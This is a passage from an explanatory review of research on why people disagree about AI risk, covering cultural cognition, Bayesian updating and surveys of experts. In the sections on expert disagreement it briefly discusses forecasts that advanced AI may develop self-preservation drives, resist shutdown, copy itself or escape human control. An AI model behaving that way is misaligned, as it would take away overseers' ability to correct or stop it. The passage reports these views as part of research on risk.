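Values may still have influenced attitudes to use, despite the tiny difference. People who expect benefits from AI generally want people to use it, so expected benefit can stand in for values when the model leaves them out. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also advise caution about the figures for use, because the model fitted those answers less well. Expected benefit had much less influence on support for governance, which depended more on political orientation and individualism.

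The differences are not comparable with Sjöberg's 3.4% and 9.3%, though most are larger, because "values" in this model covers general risk aversion and techno-skepticism as well as individualism and egalitarianism. One of the techno-skeptical statements, that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable", is already close to an opinion about AI. Individualism and egalitarianism therefore account for only part of each difference.

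People who scored higher on individualism expected more personal benefit from AI and were more supportive of its use, as grid-group theory predicts. People who scored higher on egalitarianism did too, which was more surprising because egalitarians had been warier than other people of many earlier technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated systems would be fairer than human hierarchies, and may not yet have heard much about biased algorithms.

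Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. In pilot surveys, Kahan's mixture of statements for and against each worldview gave inconsistent results, so the researchers kept only statements in favour. People who tend to agree would therefore score high on both individualism and egalitarianism, and if they also rated AI generously, both worldviews would seem to increase support for it. Risk aversion, another trait that usually makes people wary of technology, also went with support for AI. Removing the least attentive respondents changed the main results only slightly, which is some evidence against this explanation, though attentive people can also have a habit of agreeing.

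Attitudes to autonomous weapons may depend heavily on what people know. Egalitarians among the public were more willing than others to support these weapons, but egalitarian students were less willing. The survey's description of the weapons included both a possible arms race and fewer soldiers in danger. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that the campaign against such weapons had reached people in the field but not the public, who may have been thinking of the soldiers. Grid-group theory can accommodate this difference, because people cannot tell whether a danger discredits their rivals until they know who is responsible for it.

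Comparing the two samples also complicates any simple link between worldview and caution. The students were less individualist and more egalitarian than the public, and they were much keener on using AI, scoring 1.17 points higher on a five-point scale. Yet they supported government regulation almost exactly as much as the public. They were also younger, richer and much more likely to be male, so their worldviews may explain little of their enthusiasm.

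These findings are now dated, because the survey took place a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. It described AI to respondents as software that recognizes faces, blocks spam and predicts what shoppers will buy. Fewer than half of the American adults surveyed expected AI to benefit them, and few held strong opinions. The survey did not ask about AI escaping human control. The closest it came to catastrophic risk was a mention of an arms race in its description of weapons.

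### Surveys since ChatGPT

Later research on AI has often cited grid-group theory without using its scales. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discourse about ChatGPT, discusses individualism and egalitarianism but treats culture as a property of countries. Comparing countries cannot show whether egalitarians and individualists within one country disagree about AI, which is the question the theory addresses.

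*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* comes closer to the theory but also lacks a worldview scale. Its authors sorted 5,255 Americans into four types by their answers to nine questions about AI's risks. The largest type, "Concerned Pragmatists", made up 43%, and "Extreme Alarm" made up 29%. The types who worried more about AI also worried more about speeding, drunk drivers and other road dangers, which the authors count as evidence for grid-group theory.

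A correlation between concern about AI and concern about traffic is poor evidence that worldview shapes either one. If some people simply worry more than others, the two concerns will rise together whatever anyone's worldview is. Sjöberg's respondents showed the same tendency. Douglas and Wildavsky make the bolder claim that people who fear one kind of danger will play down another, which the correlation does not support.

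Other surveys have measured values that resemble worldviews. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that Americans' concerns about AI were related to their trust in science, their experience with chatbots, and whether they preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation. This last preference is close to the contrast between egalitarians, who see nature as fragile, and individualists, who see it as robust. But it is also a preference about technology itself, so its link to concerns about AI cannot show that ideas about how to organise society are responsible for them.

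*Who Is Skeptical About Scientific Innovation?* (2023) compared several worldview variables in two Dutch samples totalling 614 people. Spirituality was a key predictor of skepticism about AI, nanotechnology and human gene editing. Spirituality doesn't obviously fit into grid-group theory, since a spiritual person may prefer any of the theory's four ways of organising society.

The largest recent study also gives the least support for inferring people's opinions about AI from their general values. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used provisional data from the World Values Survey, which asked 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories whether AI was good or bad for humanity. They sorted the respondents into eleven groups by values and social position, without looking at their views on AI. The share with a favourable view ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups,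 so most of the disagreement about AI was between people in the same group.

The best predictor of a favourable view of AI was optimism about science and technology, which was among the leading predictors in every country. Other values had less consistent effects. Secular reasoning was associated with a favourable view in a group of moderate secular people, but there were signs of the opposite among people who trusted institutions and joined civic organisations. Flanders and Nungsari did not use grid-group scales, so their results do not refute the theory, but the results make it less likely that a given worldview has the same effect on opinions of AI everywhere.

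### Testing worldviews against the ranking of dangers

None of these studies measured both people's worldviews and how they rank near-term harms against catastrophic risk. On this evidence, the theory's explanation of the split is untested, even among the public.

A correlation between worldview and concern about AI would not be enough, because the split is over how people rank the two dangers. If *n* is again a person's concern about near-term harms, *c* their concern about catastrophic risk and *w* their worldview score, the covariance that matters is

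cov(*w*, *n* − *c*) = cov(*w*, *n*) − cov(*w*, *c*).

It is zero when worldview is equally related to both concerns, for instance if egalitarians rate each danger two points higher than individualists do. The theory can explain the split only if worldview is more strongly related to one concern than to the other.

Researchers would also have to avoid the overlap that inflated some of the correlations with Dake's scales. Responses to Kahan's statements about discrimination would predict concern about biased hiring software almost by definition, so researchers could drop those statements or also measure *n* with questions about misinformation and job loss.

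The theory's predictions about an AI that escapes control depend on whom people blame, so a good test would vary the blame. Researchers could measure everyone's worldview, then randomly assign half of them to read that such an AI could result from companies cutting corners on safety. The other half would read the same warning from a company executive who wants the government to license AI developers. Egalitarians should be more alarmed by the version that blames the companies, while individualists should doubt both. If egalitarians reacted the same way to both, the theory would have failed a prediction made in advance, which its defenders would find harder to explain away.

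Such a study would be cheap. With 1,000 respondents, a simple test would detect a correlation as small as 0.1 between worldview and *n* − *c* nearly nine times in ten. The experiment would need more people because it compares reactions within each worldview, but an ordinary online survey could recruit them. A separate survey would need to ask the same questions of people who work in AI ethics and in AI safety. If the two communities had similar worldviews, differences in worldview could not be the cause of their quarrel, though grid-group theory could still describe it as a split between sects.

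## How group identity shapes the reading of evidence

Surveys can show that people with certain values tend to fear certain dangers, but they reveal little about how values would produce those fears. Kahan and his colleagues propose that people engage in identity-protective cognition, which means reading evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their group. In a series of experiments, the researchers randomly varied what people read or who seemed to have written it, to measure causes as well as correlations.

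If the theory is correct, more evidence about AI could leave people as divided as before, or more so. Critics mostly accept that the divisions exist but dispute the theory's explanation for them. They argue that people who start from different beliefs and trust different sources will draw different conclusions from the same text, even if they all want only the truth.

### How a belief becomes a badge

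Most factual questions do not divide people by group. As Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) point out in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Americans do not split along political lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phone radiation is dangerous. On such questions, people at every level of scientific knowledge generally come to believe what the best evidence supports.

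People begin to split over a risk when they associate each position on it with a particular kind of person. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group at Yale, compares two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses. When American health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all children, hardly anyone objected, and most states adopted the recommendation. But the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, led to fights in legislatures across the country. Women's groups campaigned for compulsory vaccination of schoolgirls, and traditional religious groups campaigned against it. In those same years, more than 90% of children were getting the hepatitis B vaccine.

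Once a risk has a social meaning, a belief about it signals loyalty. Suppose a man lives in a town where nearly everyone thinks climate change is a hoax. His private opinion has no measurable effect on the climate, but if he announces that the scientists are right, he may lose friends and customers. Kahan and his colleagues conclude that it is rational for him, as an individual, to believe what his neighbours believe. In their account, the process is mostly unconscious, and he sincerely believes what he says. If everyone does the same, however, society will be slow to recognise real dangers.

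The man will then treat evidence differently depending on whether it supports his town's view. He may look for studies that do, accept them at face value and search the others for flaws. He may also decide that a scientist who disagrees with the town is not much of an expert. Skilled reasoners can do all of this more easily, so the theory predicts that they will be the most divided. The Cultural Cognition Project has found signs, however, that curiosity about science does not increase division in this way. The rival view, which Kahan and his colleagues call the science comprehension thesis, is that people disagree because they understand science badly, so skilled reasoners should be the least divided.

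### A technology that few people had heard of

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, let Kahan's group study opinions as they formed. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 survey of 1,862 American adults. About 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Yet 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits, according to *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009).

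About 1,500 respondents read only a brief definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph about possible benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing, better medical treatments and cheaper energy, and one about possible risks, such as invisible spying devices and illness from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then judged whether the risks or the benefits would be greater. The researchers compared two separate groups because people who answer the same question before and after reading may change their answer to seem open-minded.

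In the experiment, information divided people. Compared with those who had read only the definition, people with individualistic and hierarchical values saw more benefit after reading the balanced paragraphs, while people with egalitarian and communitarian values saw more risk. Earlier polls had found that people who knew about nanotechnology tended to like it, and some researchers had expected support to grow as more people learned about it. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, the group's 2009 paper on the study, also found that familiarity was probably not the reason people liked it. People with individualistic values were more likely both to have heard of nanotechnology and to approve of it.

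People's associations with the technology also mattered. In a later experiment that Kahan and Rejeski describe, individualists saw greater benefits in nanotechnology when the text emphasised consumer goods, while egalitarians and communitarians saw greater risks. The pattern reversed when the text emphasised pollution monitoring.

These results fit Kahan's broader thesis of cultural cognition, but they are weaker evidence that people were protecting their standing. Hardly anyone's friends had a view on nanotechnology in 2006, so no opinion about it could have signalled loyalty. Someone who remembered asbestos might have worried about tiny particles, and someone who had seen many health scares come to nothing might have ignored the warning, without either of them considering what their friends would say.

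### Deciding who is an expert

People can rarely check scientific claims for themselves, so their beliefs often depend on whom they accept as an expert. In 2011, Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman published *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*, an experiment with about 1,500 American adults. Participants read about fictional scientists with credentials such as posts at leading universities and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers randomly varied what each scientist concluded about climate change, nuclear waste or carrying concealed handguns, then asked participants whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

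Egalitarian communitarians were more than 70 percentage points more likely than hierarchical individualists to accept the scientist as an expert when he called climate change an established danger. When he described the evidence as unsettled, hierarchical individualists were over 50 points more likely to accept him. If people decide who counts as an expert this way in ordinary life, each side can sincerely believe that most experts agree with it.

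In another experiment, the researchers kept the arguments the same and changed the speakers. Kahan, Braman and colleagues surveyed 1,538 American adults in 2007 for *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why* (2008; final version 2010). One group of 254 people read no arguments. Another 252 read one argument for vaccinating all girls and one against, without learning who had written them. The argument in favour centred on protection against cancer, and the argument against was that the vaccine could have side effects and would make girls feel safe enough to have unprotected sex.

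The remaining 1,032 people read the same two arguments, each shown with a photograph of a fictional professor and a list of his books. The four professors were all white men, each with a different combination of values. One had written *The War on American Manhood* and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. The researchers had already checked that other people could guess the professors' values from the pictures and titles. They then assigned professors to arguments at random and calculated how close each reader's values were to those of the two professors he or she saw.

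Readers rated the vaccine on several questions, which the researchers combined into a scale from 1 (mostly benefit) to 4 (mostly risk). The table shows the researchers' estimates for the two groups they expected to differ most.

| What people read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without authors | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
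| Each group's likely view, from a professor who shares its values | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Each group's likely view, from a professor who opposes its values | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, from professors equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

The gap nearly disappeared when people heard the unwelcome argument from someone like themselves and the welcome one from someone unlike themselves. The arguments were randomly assigned to the professors, so this is good evidence that a speaker's apparent values affect how people judge a risk.

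The effect of the speaker was modest, however. The largest possible mismatch between the professors moved each group's rating by about 0.17 points from its level when the professors were equally close to the group. Reading the arguments raised the average rating by half a point. Worldview and closeness to the professors together explained only 7% of the differences in the ratings. The arguments made both groups more worried rather than pushing them in opposite directions, and the increase was more than twice as large among hierarchical individualists.

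Kahan and his colleagues describe relying on people with similar values as a normal and usually reliable way of learning, because people find it easier to judge the knowledge of someone who shares their outlook. Such reliance need not be self-deception either. A parent who thinks schools should promote abstinence may reasonably expect a like-minded professor to have studied the consequences the parent cares about.

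### Skilled reasoners and the gun ban

The best-known experiment tested the prediction about skilled reasoners. In 2013, Kahan, Peters and their colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a problem about a fictional study. They also used nine word problems to measure each participant's numeracy, which is the ability and willingness to reason carefully with numbers. The average participant solved 3.7 of the nine.

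Some participants saw the results of a trial of a new skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The question was whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who did not. The two groups were different sizes, so the right comparison is between proportions. About 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with about 84% of those who did not, so in this trial the cream did harm. Many people instead notice that 223 is much bigger than 75, or bigger than 107, and conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so in their version the cream worked.

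The remaining participants saw the same numbers in a study of cities, some of which had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The correct answer was that crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban in one version, and more likely to rise in the other. The task was as difficult as before, but the answer had a political meaning.

Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong. Numeracy helped a great deal when the problem was about a skin cream, and 75% of the most numerate tenth of participants answered correctly. When it was about a gun ban, only 57% of that tenth did. Liberal Democrats did better when the data showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when the data showed the opposite.

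The researchers then estimated how much more often people answered correctly when the right answer suited their politics. The gap was 25 percentage points for people who had solved three of the nine numeracy problems and 45 points for those who had solved seven. No such gap appeared for the skin cream. High numeracy made people more likely to find a correct answer they liked, by 21 points for conservatives and 32 for liberals, but gave them no clear advantage when the correct answer was unwelcome.

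Kahan and his colleagues call this motivated numeracy. They think numerate people accepted the obvious answer if they liked it and calculated only if they did not. The finding contradicts the science comprehension thesis. It also implies that the people best able to understand technical evidence about AI risks would be the best at explaining it away.

However, the crucial figure, the 20-point difference between the two gaps, has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

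### Attempts to repeat the result

In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with a sample large enough to have a good chance of detecting the effect. They published their analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose a favourable method after seeing the data. They did not find that numeracy increased political bias.

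Other studies have given mixed results. Nurse and Grant adapted the problem to climate change with 504 Australian adults and reported results in line with the original. Lind and colleagues adapted it to immigration and crime in Sweden, where numeracy seemed to protect people against bias. Ballarini and Sloman also failed to find motivated numeracy while testing a way to reduce bias, although a guest writer for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether their study was close enough to the original to count as a replication.

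The preregistered study deserves the most weight because it tested the original claim directly. The Swedish and Australian studies changed both the country and the topic, so it is hard to say why their results differ. On balance, the claim that skilled reasoners are more biased now looks doubtful. The failed replication is weaker evidence against the simpler claim that people are more likely to accept a result that suits their politics, since they could do this to the same degree regardless of how skilled they are at reasoning.

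### How two honest readers can move apart

Even where the results hold up, they may not show motivated reasoning, as the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in *Nature Climate Change* in 2019. People who only want to be accurate still have to decide which evidence is credible, and they may disagree about that. A conservative who discounts a climate report out of sincere distrust of its source will look the same to an observer as one who is protecting an identity.

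In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a related problem with the design of the experiments. Researchers can randomly assign people to read a result that suits their politics or one that does not, but people's politics also go with what they already believe to be true. A Democrat who rejects a study showing that a gun ban increased crime may dislike the conclusion, or may find it surprising given everything else they have read. The usual experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

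Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how far apart honest people can move. It is simplest to state in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much the evidence favours one possibility over the other. For a warning, it is the chance of hearing the warning if the danger is real, divided by the chance of hearing it if the danger is not real.

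Suppose Maya and Leo both think there is a 10% chance that a certain AI system is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. An expert then warns that it is. Maya thinks the expert would give this warning 80% of the time if the system were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were not. She therefore considers the warning four times as likely if the system is dangerous, so her odds rise to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%.

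Leo suspects that the expert's employer benefits from making its products sound powerful. He also thinks a real danger would make the company nervous about lawsuits, so he estimates that the expert would give the warning 40% of the time if the danger were real and 50% if it were not. His ratio is 0.8, so his new odds are 0.8 to 9 and his probability falls to about 8%.

Maya and Leo began in complete agreement, read the same words and reasoned correctly, yet they ended up 23 percentage points apart. More warnings of the same kind would widen the gap. If each treated three such warnings as independent evidence, Maya would reach about 88% and Leo would fall to about 5%. The nanotechnology experiment could have worked the same way if egalitarians trusted the paragraph about risks and individualists trusted the one about benefits.

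Different starting points can also widen a gap without any disagreement about trust. Someone who starts at 1% and accepts Maya's ratio of 4 rises only to about 4%, so the gap between them and Maya grows from 9 points to 27. Both have become more worried, as both groups did in the HPV experiment.

Prior beliefs can even explain some of the disagreement about who is an expert. Imagine a woman who is 90% sure that climate change is dangerous. She thinks that true experts are right about such questions 90% of the time and that other people are right half the time. Based on a scientist's credentials, she thinks there is an 80% chance that he is a true expert. If he then says that climate change is not dangerous, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to 59%. If he says that it is dangerous, the chance rises to 87%. She is judging him by his conclusion, as a patient would reasonably judge a doctor who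 recommended smoking.

An unexpected finding in the gun experiment also suggests that prior beliefs matter. Participants of average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the ban increased crime. Kahan and his colleagues suggest that many people across the political spectrum already expected such bans to fail. If a shared expectation could affect answers that much, expectations that differ by party could explain part of the partisan gap.

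Tappin, Pennycook and Rand also ran two studies that addressed the problem. They asked Americans how likely certain politically charged statements were to be true, gave them a clue of known reliability, and asked again. They then compared each person's new belief with the one Bayes' rule recommends. They found little evidence that analytic thinkers were more politically biased. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the belief Bayes' rule recommends.

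These studies weaken the case that intelligence makes bias worse. However, the Bayesian account explains only how Maya and Leo use their likelihood ratios, not where the ratios came from. Leo may have learned to distrust companies by watching them mislead people, or he may have picked up the distrust from friends without wanting to please them. He may also have chosen a low ratio because he disliked the conclusion a high one would support, which would be identity-protective cognition.

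### Warnings from the companies that build AI

The HPV vaccine offers a precedent for a warning from an interested party. Its manufacturer, Merck, paid for much of the campaign to make vaccination compulsory. In 2007, the conservative governor of Texas, Rick Perry, ordered a vaccination programme for schoolgirls, and observers thought his support might soften opposition on the right. Then the news broke that Merck had contributed to his re-election campaign. In the uproar that followed, the state legislature overturned his order. Kahan and his colleagues cite this case to argue that an unexpected messenger stops being persuasive once people suspect someone arranged for the messenger to speak.

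Executives of AI companies are in a similar position when they warn that AI could cause human extinction. According to the theory of identity-protective cognition, people's reactions will depend on what the warning has come to mean in their group. Researchers would risk their colleagues' respect by taking the warning seriously in an AI ethics group that regards talk of extinction as industry propaganda, or by doubting it in an AI safety group that regards it as the most important fact in the world. Both groups contain people skilled at evaluating evidence, so the theory in its original form predicts that discussion among their most capable members will be especially unproductive.

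Among the public, by contrast, skilled reasoners should be no more divided than anyone else until people come to associate beliefs about AI with a party or a way of life. The nanotechnology experiment suggests that people with different values might start to disagree before then, as soon as they hear what AI is for. Someone who mainly associates AI with corporate profits would react differently from someone who mainly associates it with new medicines.

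According to the Bayesian account, people should consider why the executive is speaking. A warning that helps sell a product or keep out competitors is weak evidence, because the company would have a reason to issue it even if the danger were imaginary. A warning that goes against the speaker's interests is stronger evidence. If a company reported that its best-selling system had failed a safety test, Leo would have to ask why it would invent the failure, and his ratio could rise above 1. He might also listen to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. On this account, people who disagree about AI should move closer to agreement when they see evidence from a source both sides trust or a test both sides can check.

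Both accounts predict that many AI ethics researchers will dismiss an executive's warning about extinction, so the fact that many do cannot show which account is right. It would help to ask people how reliable a source is before they learn what it concluded. Suppose they give a laboratory's safety team an 80% chance of being competent and then read that the team found a serious danger. As with the climate scientist, people who had thought the danger unlikely could reasonably lose some confidence in the team, and researchers who had measured those earlier beliefs could use Bayes' rule to calculate how much. If the rule called for a drop to 59%, prior beliefs would be enough to explain a drop of that size, but not a drop to 20%.

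## Do experts disagree about values or about forecasts?

Two people may rank AI's dangers differently because they expect different futures, or because they expect the same future and care about different things. More evidence can settle a disagreement about forecasts but not one about values, which might instead be resolved through bargaining or compromise.

Three studies have examined why experts disagree about AI risk, and all three point more to forecasts and beliefs about how AI works than to moral values. But they mostly compare people who fear a catastrophe with people who don't, and none was designed to study AI ethics researchers.

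### Two ways to reach opposite priorities

Suppose Nora and Erik advise a foundation that can pay for one of two programmes. One would prevent 100,000 deaths from near-term harms. The other would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by a hundredth of its current size. Nora and Erik both want to save as many living people as possible, but Nora puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and Erik puts it at 0.01%.

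Nora estimates that the catastrophe programme lowers the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4.95%, which saves 4 million lives on average, so she chooses it. Erik estimates that the same programme saves 8,000 lives on average, so he chooses the near-term programme. The two programmes would be equally good if the probability of catastrophe were 0.125%. Anyone who shares their values should choose the catastrophe programme if they think the probability is higher than that, and the near-term programme if they think it is lower.

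Ines agrees with Erik that the chance is 0.01%, but she also counts future generations. She expects another 800 billion people to live if humanity survives, and she values their lives as much as those of people today. By her estimate, the catastrophe programme saves an average of 808,000 lives, so she sides with Nora. She would still do so if she gave each future life an eighth of the weight of a present one, because the total would be 108,000.

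Evidence could bring Nora's and Erik's forecasts closer. Erik should raise his estimate of the risk if AI systems began to resist shutdown, and Nora should lower hers if increasingly capable systems stayed obedient for decades. Neither finding would help Erik decide whether to count people who may never exist.

Asking two people what each would do if the other's forecast were right is a simple way to find out what kind of disagreement they have. Erik would switch programmes at once. Someone who still put near-term harms first at 5% would need another reason. They might feel a special duty to people society already treats unfairly, which is a value, or doubt that the catastrophe programme would work, which is a belief about cause and effect.

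### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, the three management scholars behind *Why They Disagree*, developed a way to separate such reasons in what people actually say. In the version of September 2026, they sort the premises of an argument into five types:

- Factual premises describe how things are or have been, such as "no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs".
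- Forecasts describe how things will be, such as "superintelligence will arrive gradually".
- Causal premises describe what leads to what, such as "good AIs can stop rogue ones".
- Definitional premises describe what a term covers, such as what counts as a genuine relationship.
- Evaluative premises describe what is good or bad.

They applied this scheme to transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, and its guests have included many leading AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately extracted the guests' arguments about AI's risks and effects, and a third compared the results and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions with their supporting premises. In 76% of cases the speaker had left at least one premise unstated, and the models filled it in on the assumption that the speaker meant to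 be coherent. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. They counted a pair as a real conflict only if nobody could hold both conclusions at once, and 82.0% of the pairs met this test. The figure was 36.9% for jobs and 25.7% for AI's effects on human relationships, mainly through artificial companions, so in most of the pairs about relationships both speakers could be right.

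For each real conflict, the models looked for incompatible premises and picked out the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others. For example, Yann LeCun argues that AI's catastrophic risks are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven disagreements between the two men, three of them roots. The first is about a forecast, whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is a causal question about whether well-behaved AIs could contain rogue ones. The third is a factual question about whether humanity's record of countering dangerous technologies applies to one that may allow no second chance. The other four, including whether better AI is automatically safer, followed from the disagreement over the forecast.

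The table shows the average share of each type among the root disagreements.

| Type of root disagreement | Extinction | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

Causal beliefs and forecasts together account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements about extinction and more than four-fifths of those about jobs. In the extinction debate, optimists and pessimists invoked values more often than they disagreed about them. Values made up 16.6% of the premises but only 11.1% of the root disagreements.

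On companionship, by contrast, the models found only evaluative disagreements between Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Kuyda argued on the podcast that conversations with AI can reduce loneliness, and cited measurements of how users felt. Huberman did not dispute the measurements but objected that human contact is worth more. There was more evaluative disagreement than the mix of premises would predict, but the podcast had few conclusions on this topic, and the excess is too small to rule out chance.

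The results for jobs and companionship also show that disputes about near-term harms are not all of one kind. Forecasts matter most of all for jobs, so it is wrong to assume that arguments about extinction are about predictions while arguments about present harms are about justice.

### What the podcast leaves out

The doctoral students checked only how the models extracted arguments. The classification of disagreements, which produced the percentages, rests almost entirely on the models' judgement. The percentages also give every disagreement equal weight, though a single disagreement about future generations can outweigh several about technology. Koçak and colleagues note that LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and take this as a sign that the two share the relevant values. But Erik and Ines also agree that extinction is unacceptable, and they would still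 spend the foundation's money differently.

Some of the evaluative disagreements, however, have little to do with morality and instead concern what counts as good evidence. For example, the chemist Lee Cronin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom disagree over whether anyone can validly assign probabilities to an AI catastrophe. The 11.1% figure may therefore overstate how common purely moral disagreement about extinction is.

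The choice of guests is a bigger problem for explaining the split. One host chose them all, and they spoke far more about extinction and control than about discrimination. Each conclusion could have up to three topic labels. Of the 3,215 labels, 50 were for bias and fairness, 209 for existential risk, and 324 for alignment and control. The researchers also compared optimists with pessimists on one topic at a time. An AI ethicist who dismisses extinction risk but fears biased hiring software would count as an optimist on one topic and a pessimist on the other, and the comparison would not show why she gives priority to biased hiring.

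One comparison failed because the two experts were addressing different questions. The economist Paul Krugman, discussing what is happening to jobs, concluded that automation today is no different in kind from earlier waves. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, discussing which problems deserve attention, concluded that talk of aligning advanced AI distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible but found no conflicting premises. Which problems deserve attention is the question that divides AI ethics from AI safety, and a method that searches for conflicting claims about the same topic is poorly suited to it.

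### Tools or agents

Surveys can reach researchers who don't appear on podcasts. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

The respondents rated nine statements about advanced AI, and their answers formed two clusters. Those in the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that humans could always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that warnings of catastrophe were generally overblown. Those in the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

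The clusters concern what AI is and how it will behave, as did the main dispute on the podcast. Optimists there argued that AI will lack the urge to dominate because engineers, not evolution, design it, while pessimists expected a superintelligence to pursue goals that leave no place for humans. The one plainly moral statement in Field's survey was that some AIs may have a welfare of their own that people should care about, and agreement with it had little connection to the other answers. That is some evidence against a moral explanation for the split, but Field did not ask about future generations or fairness, which are more likely to affect how people rank AI's dangers.

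Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain AI safety ideas, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that AIs with very different goals will seek some of the same means, such as their own survival. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew it less well were more likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

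The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People who already worry about catastrophe also have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. They know the terms and worry about the risk, so they alone could produce much of the correlation. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three of which warned about powerful technology, and found no clear effect on their opinions. This result doesn't support the idea that information changes experts' minds, though a short passage may be too little to do so.

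The survey found some common ground. Although 43% of respondents agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The response rate was only 10%, though, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take part.

### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree. Unlike experts on a podcast or in a survey, they have to answer their critics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes one held in April and May 2023 with 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. The skeptics were mainly superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The concerned participants were AI experts recommended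 by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism.

Participants estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Not all of this small change came from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

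Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that anyone's beliefs had shifted, while 24% said that none had and 41% said it was complicated.

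The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find an AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical skeptic by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the evidence that could settle the 2100 forecast will not exist by 2030.

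The two groups agreed on more than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. Both thought there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental tasks by then. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, and the skeptics saw a 30% chance. They disagreed mostly about speed. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

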